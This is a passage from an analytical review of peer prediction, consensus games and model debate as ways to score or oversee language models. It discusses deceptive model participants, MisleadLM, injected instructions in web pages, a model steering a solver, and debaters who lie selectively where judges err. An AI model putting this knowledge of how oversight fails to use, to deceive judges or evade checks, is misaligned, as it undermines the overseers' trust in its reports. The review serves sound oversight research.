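The accuracy of one discriminator, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model, rose from 57.18% to 86.15% on ARC-Challenge. Chen and colleagues define truthfulness as reporting one's own judgement of whether an answer is correct, even if that judgement is mistaken. If the first verdicts were the model's own judgements, at least 29% of the final verdicts contradict them, so the final verdicts are more accurate but less truthful by the paper's definition.

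The payoff explains how this can happen. For yes-or-no verdicts on a group of *n* questions, the determinant equals

*n* × (answers both approve) − (answers the first approves) × (answers the second approves).

Suppose there are four questions and a peer approves three of the answers. If a discriminator approves one more answer that the peer also approves, the determinant rises by 4 − 3 = 1. If it approves the answer that the peer rejects, the determinant falls by 3. The program therefore moves the discriminator towards its peer's verdict on each question, as long as the determinant for the other group is positive. The discriminator's own judgement affects only the starting point.

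Kong's theorem doesn't cover such updates, because it compares honesty only with reporting rules that can't depend on the peer's answer to the same question. Mirror descent uses the peers' verdicts to adjust the probability for each question separately, so it can make a discriminator copy them. In the earlier example of two judges who agree 80% of the time, honesty gives a determinant of 0.15, but copying the other judge gives 0.25.

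The final accuracies fit this explanation. On ARC-Challenge, the three discriminators rose from 82.91%, 57.18% and 59.83% to 85.04%, 86.15% and 85.98%. Chen and colleagues describe the process as "cross-agent learning", in which models align with confident signals from their peers. They also write that the weakest model ended up the most accurate, but in their results this model started as the strongest on every benchmark except GPQA and gained the least on ARC-Challenge.

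A more favourable explanation is that the discriminator may have rejected too many answers while still giving right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. Lowering its approval threshold would then have improved its accuracy without any information from its peers. An experimenter could check this by adjusting each discriminator's threshold alone, or by giving it deliberately wrong peers and seeing whether it follows them, but Chen and colleagues report neither test.

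They do print the verdicts on eight ARC-Challenge questions before and after the updates. The generator had answered six of them correctly. At first, the majority verdict was right on five. For example, two of the three discriminators rejected the generator's wrong answer about what cracks the ice on Jupiter's moon Europa. After the updates, all three approved that answer, and two approved all eight. The majority verdict was therefore right on the six questions the generator had answered correctly.

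This is one small sample, but it suggests comparing the discriminators with one that approves everything, which would be as accurate as the generator without judging anything. Chen and colleagues report no separate accuracy for the generator, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from approving more of its answers. Approving everything also gives a determinant of 0 with every peer. If the eight questions formed a single batch, the updates moved those two discriminators from reports that carried some information to reports that earned nothing.

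### A truthful neighbourhood

Chen and colleagues prove that mirror descent has vanishing average regret and that the discriminators' policies converge to a truthful Nash equilibrium. The proofs assume that the policies stay close to a truthful reference policy. They suggest that a designer could enforce this by starting from a fine-tuned model that is already truthful and limiting the size of each update.

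This assumption is hard to reconcile with the result on ARC-Challenge. If the discriminator's original verdicts were truthful, it moved a long way from the truthful policy. If they were not, the process may have started outside the neighbourhood the theorem covers. The experiments used ordinary released models, with no fine-tuning for truthfulness.

The theorem also includes the claim that the truthful equilibrium is unique. This can be true only within the neighbourhood, because the full game also has the familiar equilibria in which every discriminator flips every verdict or always outputs "correct".

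Both proofs also require the payoff to be concave near honesty, so that equal steps towards honesty bring ever smaller gains. With the determinant payoff, the gains get larger. For a judge with the reporting probabilities *a* and *b* from the earlier example, the expected payment is proportional to (*a* − *b*)², and honesty makes *a* − *b* equal to 1. Raising *a* − *b* from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 units, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. A learner that could choose only *a* and *b*, and began with *a* above *b*, would still reach honesty, because the payoff rises all the way there. But the proofs as written don't establish this, and the learner in the experiments had far more freedom.

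The proofs also rely on Kong's assumptions, including that the questions in a batch are similar and that the discriminators' errors are independent given the correct answer. Chen and colleagues argue that the errors are naturally independent because the models process their inputs separately, but models can do this and still make the same mistakes. One of the three discriminators was the same model as the generator, and another was also a Qwen model. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, which tests a different peer prediction rule, concludes that shared pretraining breaks this independence.

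An ablation by Chen and colleagues, which varied the batch size from 4 to 15, gives the similarity condition some support. Accuracy on ARC-Easy hardly changed, but on the other three benchmarks it tended to fall slightly as batches grew. They suggest this is because larger batches contain more varied questions. Larger batches should otherwise help, because more questions make the determinant less noisy.

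### The solver as the player

In all of these methods, an external solver does the optimising. For a question with four possible answers, the consensus game needs sixteen numbers from the model: the probability of each answer under each of two prompts, and the probability of each verdict on each answer. Jacob and colleagues' solver then runs 5,000 updates in about a fifth of a second, without querying the model again. Chen and colleagues needed about ten minutes to query the models on a thousand questions, and less than 20 seconds to run all the updates on any one dataset.

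The model receives no description of the game and no score, so changing the payoff would change the solver's results without changing what the model does. The model would give the same sixteen numbers even if the payoff rewarded disagreement. The players here are the solver's update rules, so the condition that players maximise the payoff is easy to satisfy. The guarantee therefore covers only the policies that the solver computes.

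In the consensus game, a converged solver guarantees that neither the final generator nor the final discriminator could gain much by changing alone, given the penalty for moving away from its starting policy. This can help when a model's two ways of answering make different mistakes, because a strong correct signal from one can override a weak error from the other. The guarantee does not depend on the model's motives, and anyone with the sixteen numbers can check it.

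The guarantee doesn't prevent a developer or a model from manipulating those numbers. If a developer had trained a model to name Nairobi with probability 0.9 and to approve it with probability 0.9, the solver would raise both probabilities to almost 1, making the answer look better supported than before. A model that understood the procedure could also choose its probabilities to steer the solver towards an answer it preferred. The theorems don't limit this, because the model is not one of the players.

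## Using peer prediction to score models that were never trained on it

A developer can also use a payoff only to rank the answers of frozen models, which requires no equilibrium. If honest and accurate answers reliably score higher, the developer can keep the highest-scoring models, regardless of what made them answer that way.

### Ranking ordinary models

Qiu and colleagues write that, from the theory alone, one would expect their log-probability score to work only for models trained on it. But training on the score had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, which suggested to them that the score might already rank such models correctly.

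To find out, they combined seven collections of exam and reading questions into a set of 37,079, in 85 domains from mathematics to law. They reworded the multiple-choice questions so models had to answer in their own words. The participants were Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the expert was Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion.

The expert's prompt describes the source and the target as two students, Alice and Bob. The more Alice's answer raises the probability that the expert assigns to Bob's answer, the higher she scores. The participants finish answering before the expert reads their answers, and they never learn their scores, so any success is a selection effect.

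The larger models tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues averaged each model's results within each domain and found a correlation of 0.50 between score and accuracy.

### Weak experts and deceptive answers

A second set of experiments tested whether the score distinguishes honest answers from lies. The participants in each group were copies of one model, so they had the same abilities, but some had instructions to give false but convincing answers. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. For comparison, the same models also acted as judges and graded each answer from 1 to 10.

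The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction detected deception better as the size gap between the expert and the participants widened, and it did well even when the participants were over 100 times larger.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who has to predict a defendant's answer after hearing an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer herself, so the informant makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so her prediction improves a lot if the informant is honest and gets much worse if the informant is deceptive, which widens the gap between the two informants' scores.

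Another possible explanation is that a capable expert notices that Alice's answers are unreliable and discounts or reverses them. It could learn this from its prompt, which includes both students' answers to three earlier questions. A weak expert may penalise lies because it can't recognise them as lies. Removing the three earlier questions would help separate the explanations, since a strong expert would then have less to learn from.

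The advantage of weak experts is also irregular. Qiu and colleagues ran a further test with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. When both copies were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the honest one scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 67% with Mistral-7B, and only 44%, worse than chance, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert had the best average across all six participant models, at 74%. The choice of expert seems to matter at least as much as its size, though the experts and participants in this test differed in size by only about twenty times.

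The theorem doesn't predict these percentages. If the expert's probabilities were exact, Alice's answer would raise the log-probability of Bob's as much as his would raise hers, and the honest and deceptive copies would tie on every question. The published algorithm also pairs each participant with itself, which the proof leaves out. Apart from these self-pairings, the score can separate two participants only because real experts' probabilities are inconsistent. The score may still be useful, but the evidence for that comes from the experiment, not the proof.

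Other work also suggests that grading is weak. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) prompted an overseer model to assess how much information answers share, rather than how good they are. Under adversarial attack, one such measure still scored 0.70 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, while other approaches could fall towards chance.

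### Where the ranking fails

The overall correlation was 0.50, but it varied widely between subjects. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Each domain contributes only one point per model, so the general knowledge figure may be based on few points.

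Resistance to deception also tended to be stronger in science and mathematics. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because models' expectations about each other's answers differ less there, which is what their theorem needs. Another reason may be that the score covers the whole written answer. Two correct derivations in physics share many steps, so they overlap more than two correct answers to a question about a date, which may share little beyond the date.

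The next table shows how closely the scores tracked whether individual answers were correct. The participants here were four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Correlation of peer prediction score with correctness | Correlation of judge's grade with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
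| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers scored higher than right ones on average. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome. Such a comparison can shrink a correlation but can't make it negative, and the shrinkage needn't be severe. If half of the answers were right and normally distributed scores separated them perfectly from the wrong ones, the correlation would be 0.80.

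An expert of the same size had produced the positive correlation across domains, but with larger participants and in a comparison of averages. A score can be higher on average in subjects where models do well and still favour the wrong answer to a particular question.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) treats many such scores as estimates of mutual information, and shows that they resist manipulation only up to the error in the estimate. A developer can't measure that error directly. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best one. This is sensible, but it requires some of the ground truth that peer prediction was meant to avoid. An expert that does well on mathematics may still fail on general knowledge.

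The most serious failure for safety occurs in groups with many deceptive members. When the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and the expert was Mistral-7B, honest participants scored higher if one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher if two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

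Qiu and colleagues considered the objection that their score might only measure resemblance to a mostly honest group. They therefore repeated the test with honest and deceptive versions of three models from different developers. They also tested MisleadLM, which other researchers had trained on human feedback and which had learned to mislead people without being told to. Weaker experts again did better in both tests. Resemblance is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but the result with Mistral-7B suggests that it sometimes determines the outcome.

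### Comparing participants and comparing choices

Qiu and colleagues measure resistance to deception in two ways. The first, used for the results above, compares the scores of honest and deceptive participants in the same run, which shows whether a developer could use the scores to tell them apart. The second compares one participant's score for an honest answer with the score it would have received for a deceptive one, with everyone else's answers held fixed. This measures the incentive the participant would face if it cared about its score.

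A score can give every model an incentive to be honest and still rank a dishonest model above an honest one. Under the determinant score, the judge that always knew the right verdict but lied about a tenth of the answers beat an honest but less accurate judge, so a developer who ranked them would choose the liar. Yet the liar would have raised its own determinant from 0.20 to 0.25 by being honest. The reverse can happen in a forecasting competition, where the scores may rank honest forecasters correctly even though one of them could improve her chance of winning by exaggerating.

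In the experiment with the 360-million-parameter expert, a participant did better on the whole by being honest, no matter how many of the others were deceptive. The incentive to be honest therefore remained even in the group with three deceptive members, where sorting had become unreliable.

This comparison is closer to what the theorem is about, but it tests honesty against only one alternative, the answer a model gives when someone instructs it to deceive. The theorem covers every rule for turning a private answer into a report, including rules that produce vague answers or imitate the rest of the group.

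Neither measure shows a model responding to the score. The experimenters made the "switch" themselves by changing the prompt. To test for an incentive effect, they would have had to tell the participants how the scoring worked and then change the rule. A favourable incentive matters if a developer later trains a model on the score, or if a model starts to pursue scores on its own. Only the comparison between participants matters for ranking a frozen model's answers.

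### Truth serum for a panel of models

Another peer prediction method did worse on untrained models. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* had four language models judge 871 code-review items and predict how the others would judge them. Every variant of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. A test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

The paper gives several reasons why peer prediction's incentive guarantees may not hold for these models. The models share much of their pretraining data, so their errors are not independent. They are not strategic agents, so a rule designed to reward honesty gives them no incentive to be honest. The confidence they state is sampled text, which may not reflect a coherent belief.

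The experiment varied neither the overlap in training data nor the models' response to payoffs, so it can't show which of these caused the loss of accuracy. But a lack of strategic behaviour is a poor explanation, because one of the variants, the Surprisingly Popular rule, doesn't need voters to want a reward. It picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted, so it needs voters who report what they think and predict the others' votes well. The reward is there for people who might otherwise be dishonest, and a model that gives its best guess out of habit already reports what it thinks.

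Shared pretraining is a better explanation, but it is incomplete, because majority vote also gets an item wrong when all four models make the same mistake. The truth serum does worse than majority vote only if it overturns correct majorities more often than incorrect ones, which can happen when the models predict each other's answers poorly. Suppose three of the four models correctly label a piece of code as having a bug, but the average prediction was that 80% would do so. "No bug" then gets 25% of the answers, more than the predicted 20%, so the rule picks it as the surprisingly popular answer.

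The result could come from very few such cases. The paper reports p-values of 0.031, 0.0078 and 0.0039 for the different variants. An exact paired test gives these values if majority vote was right and the variant wrong on 6, 8 and 9 items respectively, and the truth serum never corrected a mistake by the majority. Those counts would also fit the gap of about one point. If this is what happened, fewer than ten items per variant are too few to show why the truth serum made no corrections.

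Better evidence on shared errors comes from Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions from four benchmarks and collected up to 125 votes per question. None of their five voting rules consistently beat a single answer. They also showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct or rewarded, yet some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. Models' answers can therefore be correlated without shared knowledge or strategy. But the test doesn't show that pretraining is the cause, since similar architectures or later training could have the same effect.

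The Surprisingly Popular rule's result on Humanity's Last Exam, the study's hardest benchmark, is difficult to interpret. The main text reports that reversing the rule gave 80% accuracy, which means the rule itself was usually wrong, but an appendix reports large gains from the rule on the same benchmark. There were only 35 yes-or-no questions, and the models got most of them wrong, so reversing almost any rule would appear to work well.

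Some untrained panels contain information that majority voting discards. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai et al., 2025) reports that rules using more than the vote count consistently beat standard baselines, also without training the models. This is further evidence that combining answers well doesn't require strategic voters.

The truth serum's one advantage in the code-review test was a lower calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a method is and how often it is right. The error was 21 to 32% lower than with majority vote. A method that is right on 80% of the items where its confidence is 95% has a gap of 15 points on those items. According to the paper, the error was lower because the truth serum pulls confidence towards the middle, which loses some accuracy but corrects overconfidence. Lowering the confidence of the majority vote might achieve the same without losing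 any accuracy.

### Filtering sources for a summary

Search engines increasingly answer questions with a summary of several web pages, some of which may contain false information or hidden instructions to the summarising model. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses peer prediction to decide which pages to include.

1. A program divides the pages into two groups, and a model summarises each group and splits the summary into single claims.
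2. The model records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address the claims from the other group. A page therefore can't influence the claims that decide its own score.
3. A page gains when it takes the same stance as another page on the same claim, and loses when its stance on one claim matches the other page's stance on a different claim.
4. The model writes a new summary from the pages that score above a threshold.

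This needs only a selection effect. The pages already exist, and their authors may never have heard of the score.

For the main test, Jiang and colleagues had a model write seven pages for each of about 2,400 questions: four faithful paraphrases of a reference text, one short correct answer, one deceptive page, and one that combined a false answer with instructions meant to take over the summary. On questions that people had typed into Google, an ordinary summary of all seven pages was right 25% of the time. Keeping only claims that most pages supported raised this to 39%, and filtering the pages by peer prediction raised it to 72%. On average, the paraphrases scored about 0.11, the deceptive page 0.02, and the short correct page 0.04. The filter's threshold was 0.06, so it tended to discard the short correct page as well as the deceptive one.

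The test favours the method. The faithful pages agree because they all derive from the same text, which happened to be correct. Several websites that repeat the same false article could score well for the same reason. The theorems rule out agreement from copying by assuming that pages err independently once the truth is fixed, but that assumption does not hold here.

Jiang and colleagues also tested four pages that contradicted every claim, alongside truthful pages and one with hidden instructions. A score based on agreement with the majority rated the four pages highest. Peer prediction subtracts agreement across different claims from agreement on the same claim. It gave the four pages almost exactly zero, because they agreed just as much across different claims as on the same one. The final summaries were right 74% of the time with peer prediction and 10% of the time with the majority score.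 But peer prediction is designed to defeat this kind of collusion. Four pages that told the same detailed lie would agree on particular claims, and the subtraction would not cancel that agreement.

A small test with real web pages gave less clear results. On 43 questions with conflicting sources, filtering raised accuracy from 46% to 66%, or about eight questions. Pages with hidden instructions scored only 0.021 on average, but deceptive pages scored 0.047, barely below the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages at 0.049. The dataset's labels were also unreliable, and a model that rechecked them flagged about 23% as doubtful.

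To test the incentive, Jiang and colleagues took a truthful page and reversed a growing share of its stances, and its score fell steadily. As with Qiu and colleagues' second measure, the experimenters made the changes themselves, so the result shows how much score an author would lose by lying, but not that any author responded to the incentive.

That loss could start to matter once website owners learn how the filter works, since many of them want to appear in summaries. With a fixed threshold, honesty is guaranteed only if each page makes many claims. Jiang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a lottery in which a page's chance of inclusion rises in proportion to its score. Honesty is strictly the best policy in this lottery with as few as three claims, provided that inclusion is worth the effort of checking facts. They still used the threshold in their experiments because the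 scores of reliable and unreliable pages formed clearly separate groups, which a threshold exploits directly.

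## Debates between models that were only told to argue

Most debate experiments also use frozen models. A prompt assigns each debater an answer and tells it to convince the judge. This instruction takes the place of a payoff for winning, and the result of one debate has no effect on how the models argue in the next.

### Debate against consultancy

In the usual design, two copies of a strong model defend opposing answers to a question, one right and one wrong. After about three rounds, a weaker judge picks an answer. The control is consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer while the judge asks it questions. Researchers run each consultancy twice, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one.

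Persuasive speakers affect consultancy and debate differently. Suppose a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. She judges 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones correctly, so her overall accuracy is 70%. If a better speaker raises the two acceptance rates to 95% and 70%, her accuracy falls to 62.5%. In a debate, any skill that helps both sides equally cancels out, and her accuracy depends on how much easier the right answer is to defend.

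*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the formats on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. The debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection of their arguments. The table shows the percentage of questions the judges answered correctly.

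| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Much of the benefit came from the quotes. When Khan and colleagues let the debaters show genuine quotes without arguments, the model judge did better than when it saw both quotes and arguments. It did worse with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

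Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks they tested, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images. But they call consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and they also had the judges answer without help. Most judges were more accurate with debate than without help when they could not see the source text. Debate helped little or not at all when judges had the same information as the debaters. On the text-only tasks of this kind, the strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, was less accurate after reading a debate than without help.

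Both groups noted that they had not trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Khan and colleagues called their results "weak evidence" that debate produces truthful information under optimal play. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues wrote that the theory guarantees accurate verdicts only for debaters that have converged in training. They wanted to learn about the equilibria that such training would produce, and said that win rates between prompted models give little information about those equilibria.

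### When the debaters choose their own answers

Assigning sides makes consultancy look bad, but it also helps debate by ensuring that one debater always has the right answer. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026), models instead proposed their own solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles, and the judge could accept both solutions or neither. The judge's verdicts were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. In nearly all of them, the judge did at least as well when it saw the solutions without arguments.

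Debate did worst when both solutions were wrong. On the programming tasks with GPT-5-mini as both debaters, the judge got 11% of these cases right after a debate and 62% after hearing two consultants. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who reads two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. The usual design can't reveal this problem because one of the two answers is always correct.

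A later study by the same researchers and a third author had more success with a simpler format. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and a second copy act as a critic that could agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the control, the proposer defended its solution alone. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting every solution. The table shows how many points the critic added.

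| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero, and the first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, judges mainly got better at recognising wrong solutions.

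Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With gpt-oss, for example, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters.

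Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases whether or not the two models replied to each other. The judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was also within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have obtained labels of about the same quality by asking the critic alone. This works as long as the critic gives its honest opinion. The experiment gave it no reason not to, because it was free to agree and both models could win, but the debate theorem was meant for models that may have a reason to be dishonest.

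Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had earlier approximated a free choice by selecting debates in which one side was assigned the answer the model would have given itself. When that answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often in a debate than with a lone consultant, which was about equally convincing whether right or wrong. When the answer was right, judges trusted it slightly less in a debate. A second model that argues the opposite can therefore keep a weak judge from accepting a stronger model's sincere mistakes.

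### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and assigned them true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited 507 people across five experiments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again.

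Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. This probably overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group started ten points lower before anyone had read anything, so chance alone could account for some of its improvement. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, small enough that the difference between the final figures could also be due to chance. But two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and improved from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Pooling all three debate groups gives a better estimate, a rise from about 48% to 59%.

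The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, but this decline was not statistically significant. GPT-4o and two Gemini models changed by no more than about three points.

Before reading a debate, the people were close to guessing, while the five larger models were already right 85 to 93% of the time, far more often than the people were even after reading one. A judge that already knows the answer has little to learn from a debate, which also presents it with a capable defence of the wrong answer. This difference complicates the suggestion in the paper's title that people make better use of debates than models do.

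To put the models in a similar position, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold a true or false general view of each topic. When told to hold the false view, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. Carro and colleagues caution that the prompt asked the judge both to answer from its assigned view and to revise that view if it heard good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

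Earlier studies differ on whether the judge or the debaters limit accuracy. When people chose the wrong answer in Khan and colleagues' debates, the debater with the right answer had used poor quotes in 67% of cases. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read twelve debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Better debaters could have helped in the first study, but probably not much in the second.

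### Why a high win rate doesn't make honesty the best strategy

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two aims for methods like debate. One is to train a model so that honesty is its best policy, and the other is to catch the model's false statements. Experiments with prompted debaters are relevant to the second aim because they test whether opposing arguments inform a judge. A developer who plans to use the same frozen models can test debate on questions with known answers and adopt it if it works.

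The experiments can't show that honesty is the best strategy, because the experimenter decides which debater defends the false answer. Neither debater can switch to the side that wins more often, and neither tries out different lies to see which works best.

Suppose a judge picks the right answer in 76% of debates, and its mistakes all occur on questions that a debater can recognise, perhaps because no short quote supports the right answer. A debater that always defended the truth would win 76% of the time, and one that always defended the false answer would win 24% of the time. But a debater that lied only on the questions the judge gets wrong would win every time, so honesty would not be an equilibrium despite the judge's 76% accuracy. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that assigned statements test average performance, not the worst case that an adversary could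 find.

Some of the debaters' behaviour is also hard to reconcile with trying to win, and researchers took measures that a debater pursuing the payoff wouldn't need. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, so they revised the prompts and used the most plausible wrong answers. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a line of argument consistent with its side, partly because they expected models trained to be truthful to drift towards the same position.

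This reluctance to lie probably makes the truth look easier to defend than it would be against a determined liar. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues say that honesty training may handicap the dishonest side, and suggest repeating their experiments with models trained only to be helpful.

### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Best-of-N selection adds a payoff without training the model. If it keeps the arguments that the judge finds most convincing, the model and the selection step together come closer to the player in the theorem. But a debater that is assigned a side still can't choose between honesty and lying.

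Khan and colleagues found that selection had opposite effects in consultancy and debate. With stronger selection, consultants persuaded the judge more often, especially when they were wrong, and the judge's accuracy fell. In a tournament of 20 debaters built from four language models, the more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer, and the judge reached more accurate verdicts when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued against each other. The tournament doesn't isolate the effect of trying harder to win, because persuasiveness depended more on the underlying model than on selection, and a better model may also be better at finding relevant quotes.

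Kenton, Siegel and colleagues varied only how arguments were selected. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made a debater win more often but did not make the judge significantly more accurate, which they call "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. Elasky and Nakasako found that the effect depended on the task. On puzzles with one GPT-5-mini proposer and a critic, best-of-4 selection raised the accuracy of debate verdicts from 72.6% to 80.1%, while the accuracy of consultancy verdicts fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On the corresponding programming tasks, selection helped consultancy slightly more than it helped debate. Selection applied only to the arguments, so it couldn't replace a wrong solution with a right one.

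Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) applies selection to the solutions as well, as an inexpensive stand-in for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, who did train their debaters, cite it as an evaluation study. It works in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution.
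2. A weaker judge reads each solution with each critique and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
3. The critic's selection favours the critiques that lower this probability the most.
4. The proposer's selection favours the solutions that keep the highest probability in spite of those critiques.

The main measure is how often the selected solution is correct. The proposer can now win with either a correct or an incorrect solution, so this experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether being correct helps the proposer win. On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection made the solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. When the judge also read an unselected critique, stronger selection made the solutions more often correct.

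Selecting the critiques as well made essentially no difference. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main experiments, so it could have missed a small benefit. According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's verdicts over several ordinary critiques helps a lot, and picking the harshest critique adds little beyond that in most settings.

This is good news for anyone who wants to use a frozen critic, because prompting it to look for flaws was enough. But the proposer was also frozen, and its wrong solutions were failed attempts to solve the problem rather than solutions designed to get past a critic. A proposer that pursued the payoff would look for errors the critic misses, and selecting among at most 20 solutions is a very weak version of that search. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that critic selection may start to help only when the proposer is under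 more pressure.

In one of the published transcripts, a critique wins with a false statement. The problem is to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network, and the proposed program uses a wrong formula. In the simplest counterexample, the walk starts at a central point connected to two outer ones, and its first step reaches one of them. Each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so the right answer is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but the formula gives 6.

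A weak critique also calculated 6, concluded that the formula happened to be right in this case, and left the judge's probability at 0.59. The strong critique claimed the right answer was 4 and lowered the probability to 0. Arcadia Alignment presents the strong critique as a successful counterexample. The program does fail on that input, but the right answer is not 4, so the judge's score favoured a critique that reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation.

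Persuasion by a single model gives another reason for caution. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth helped language models less than it helped human persuaders. The models were more persuasive than the humans overall, and the paper suggests that arguing for the truth may help models even less as they improve. An opponent might restore the advantage of truth, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, but there the opponent could show the judge verified quotes.

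## What happens when models and people are told what they will be paid for

In the debate experiments, a prompt told the models to win, but nobody varied what winning was worth. Other researchers have kept a model's weights fixed and changed the payoff described in its prompt, which tests directly for an incentive effect. Some only added a reward for doing well at a task the model already had. The more informative experiments changed the rules so that a different action became the best one.

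### Money for correct answers

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts. Average accuracy was 68.1% when the models were told there was no payment and 68.6% when they were promised $0.50 for each correct answer, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two other prompts told the model that it was a human participant in a research experiment. Accuracy under those prompts was 68.6% both with and without the bonus, so the models didn't imitate people who work harder for money either.

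Each of these figures averages 3,680 answers, so the experiment would probably have detected an effect of more than about three points. But the tasks left little room for such an effect. The models were already right at least 90% of the time on four of the eight tasks, and they may have lacked the ability to do better on the three hardest.

Reasoning models can write more or less reasoning before they answer. For these models, Belotti and colleagues are wrong to argue that a model has no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed computation. In the experiment, however, the amount of reasoning was already set to "high" wherever it was adjustable. The right answer to a sum is also the same whether or not anyone pays for it. A model that always tried its best would therefore have produced the same results as one that was indifferent to money.

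### Outcomes that a model prefers

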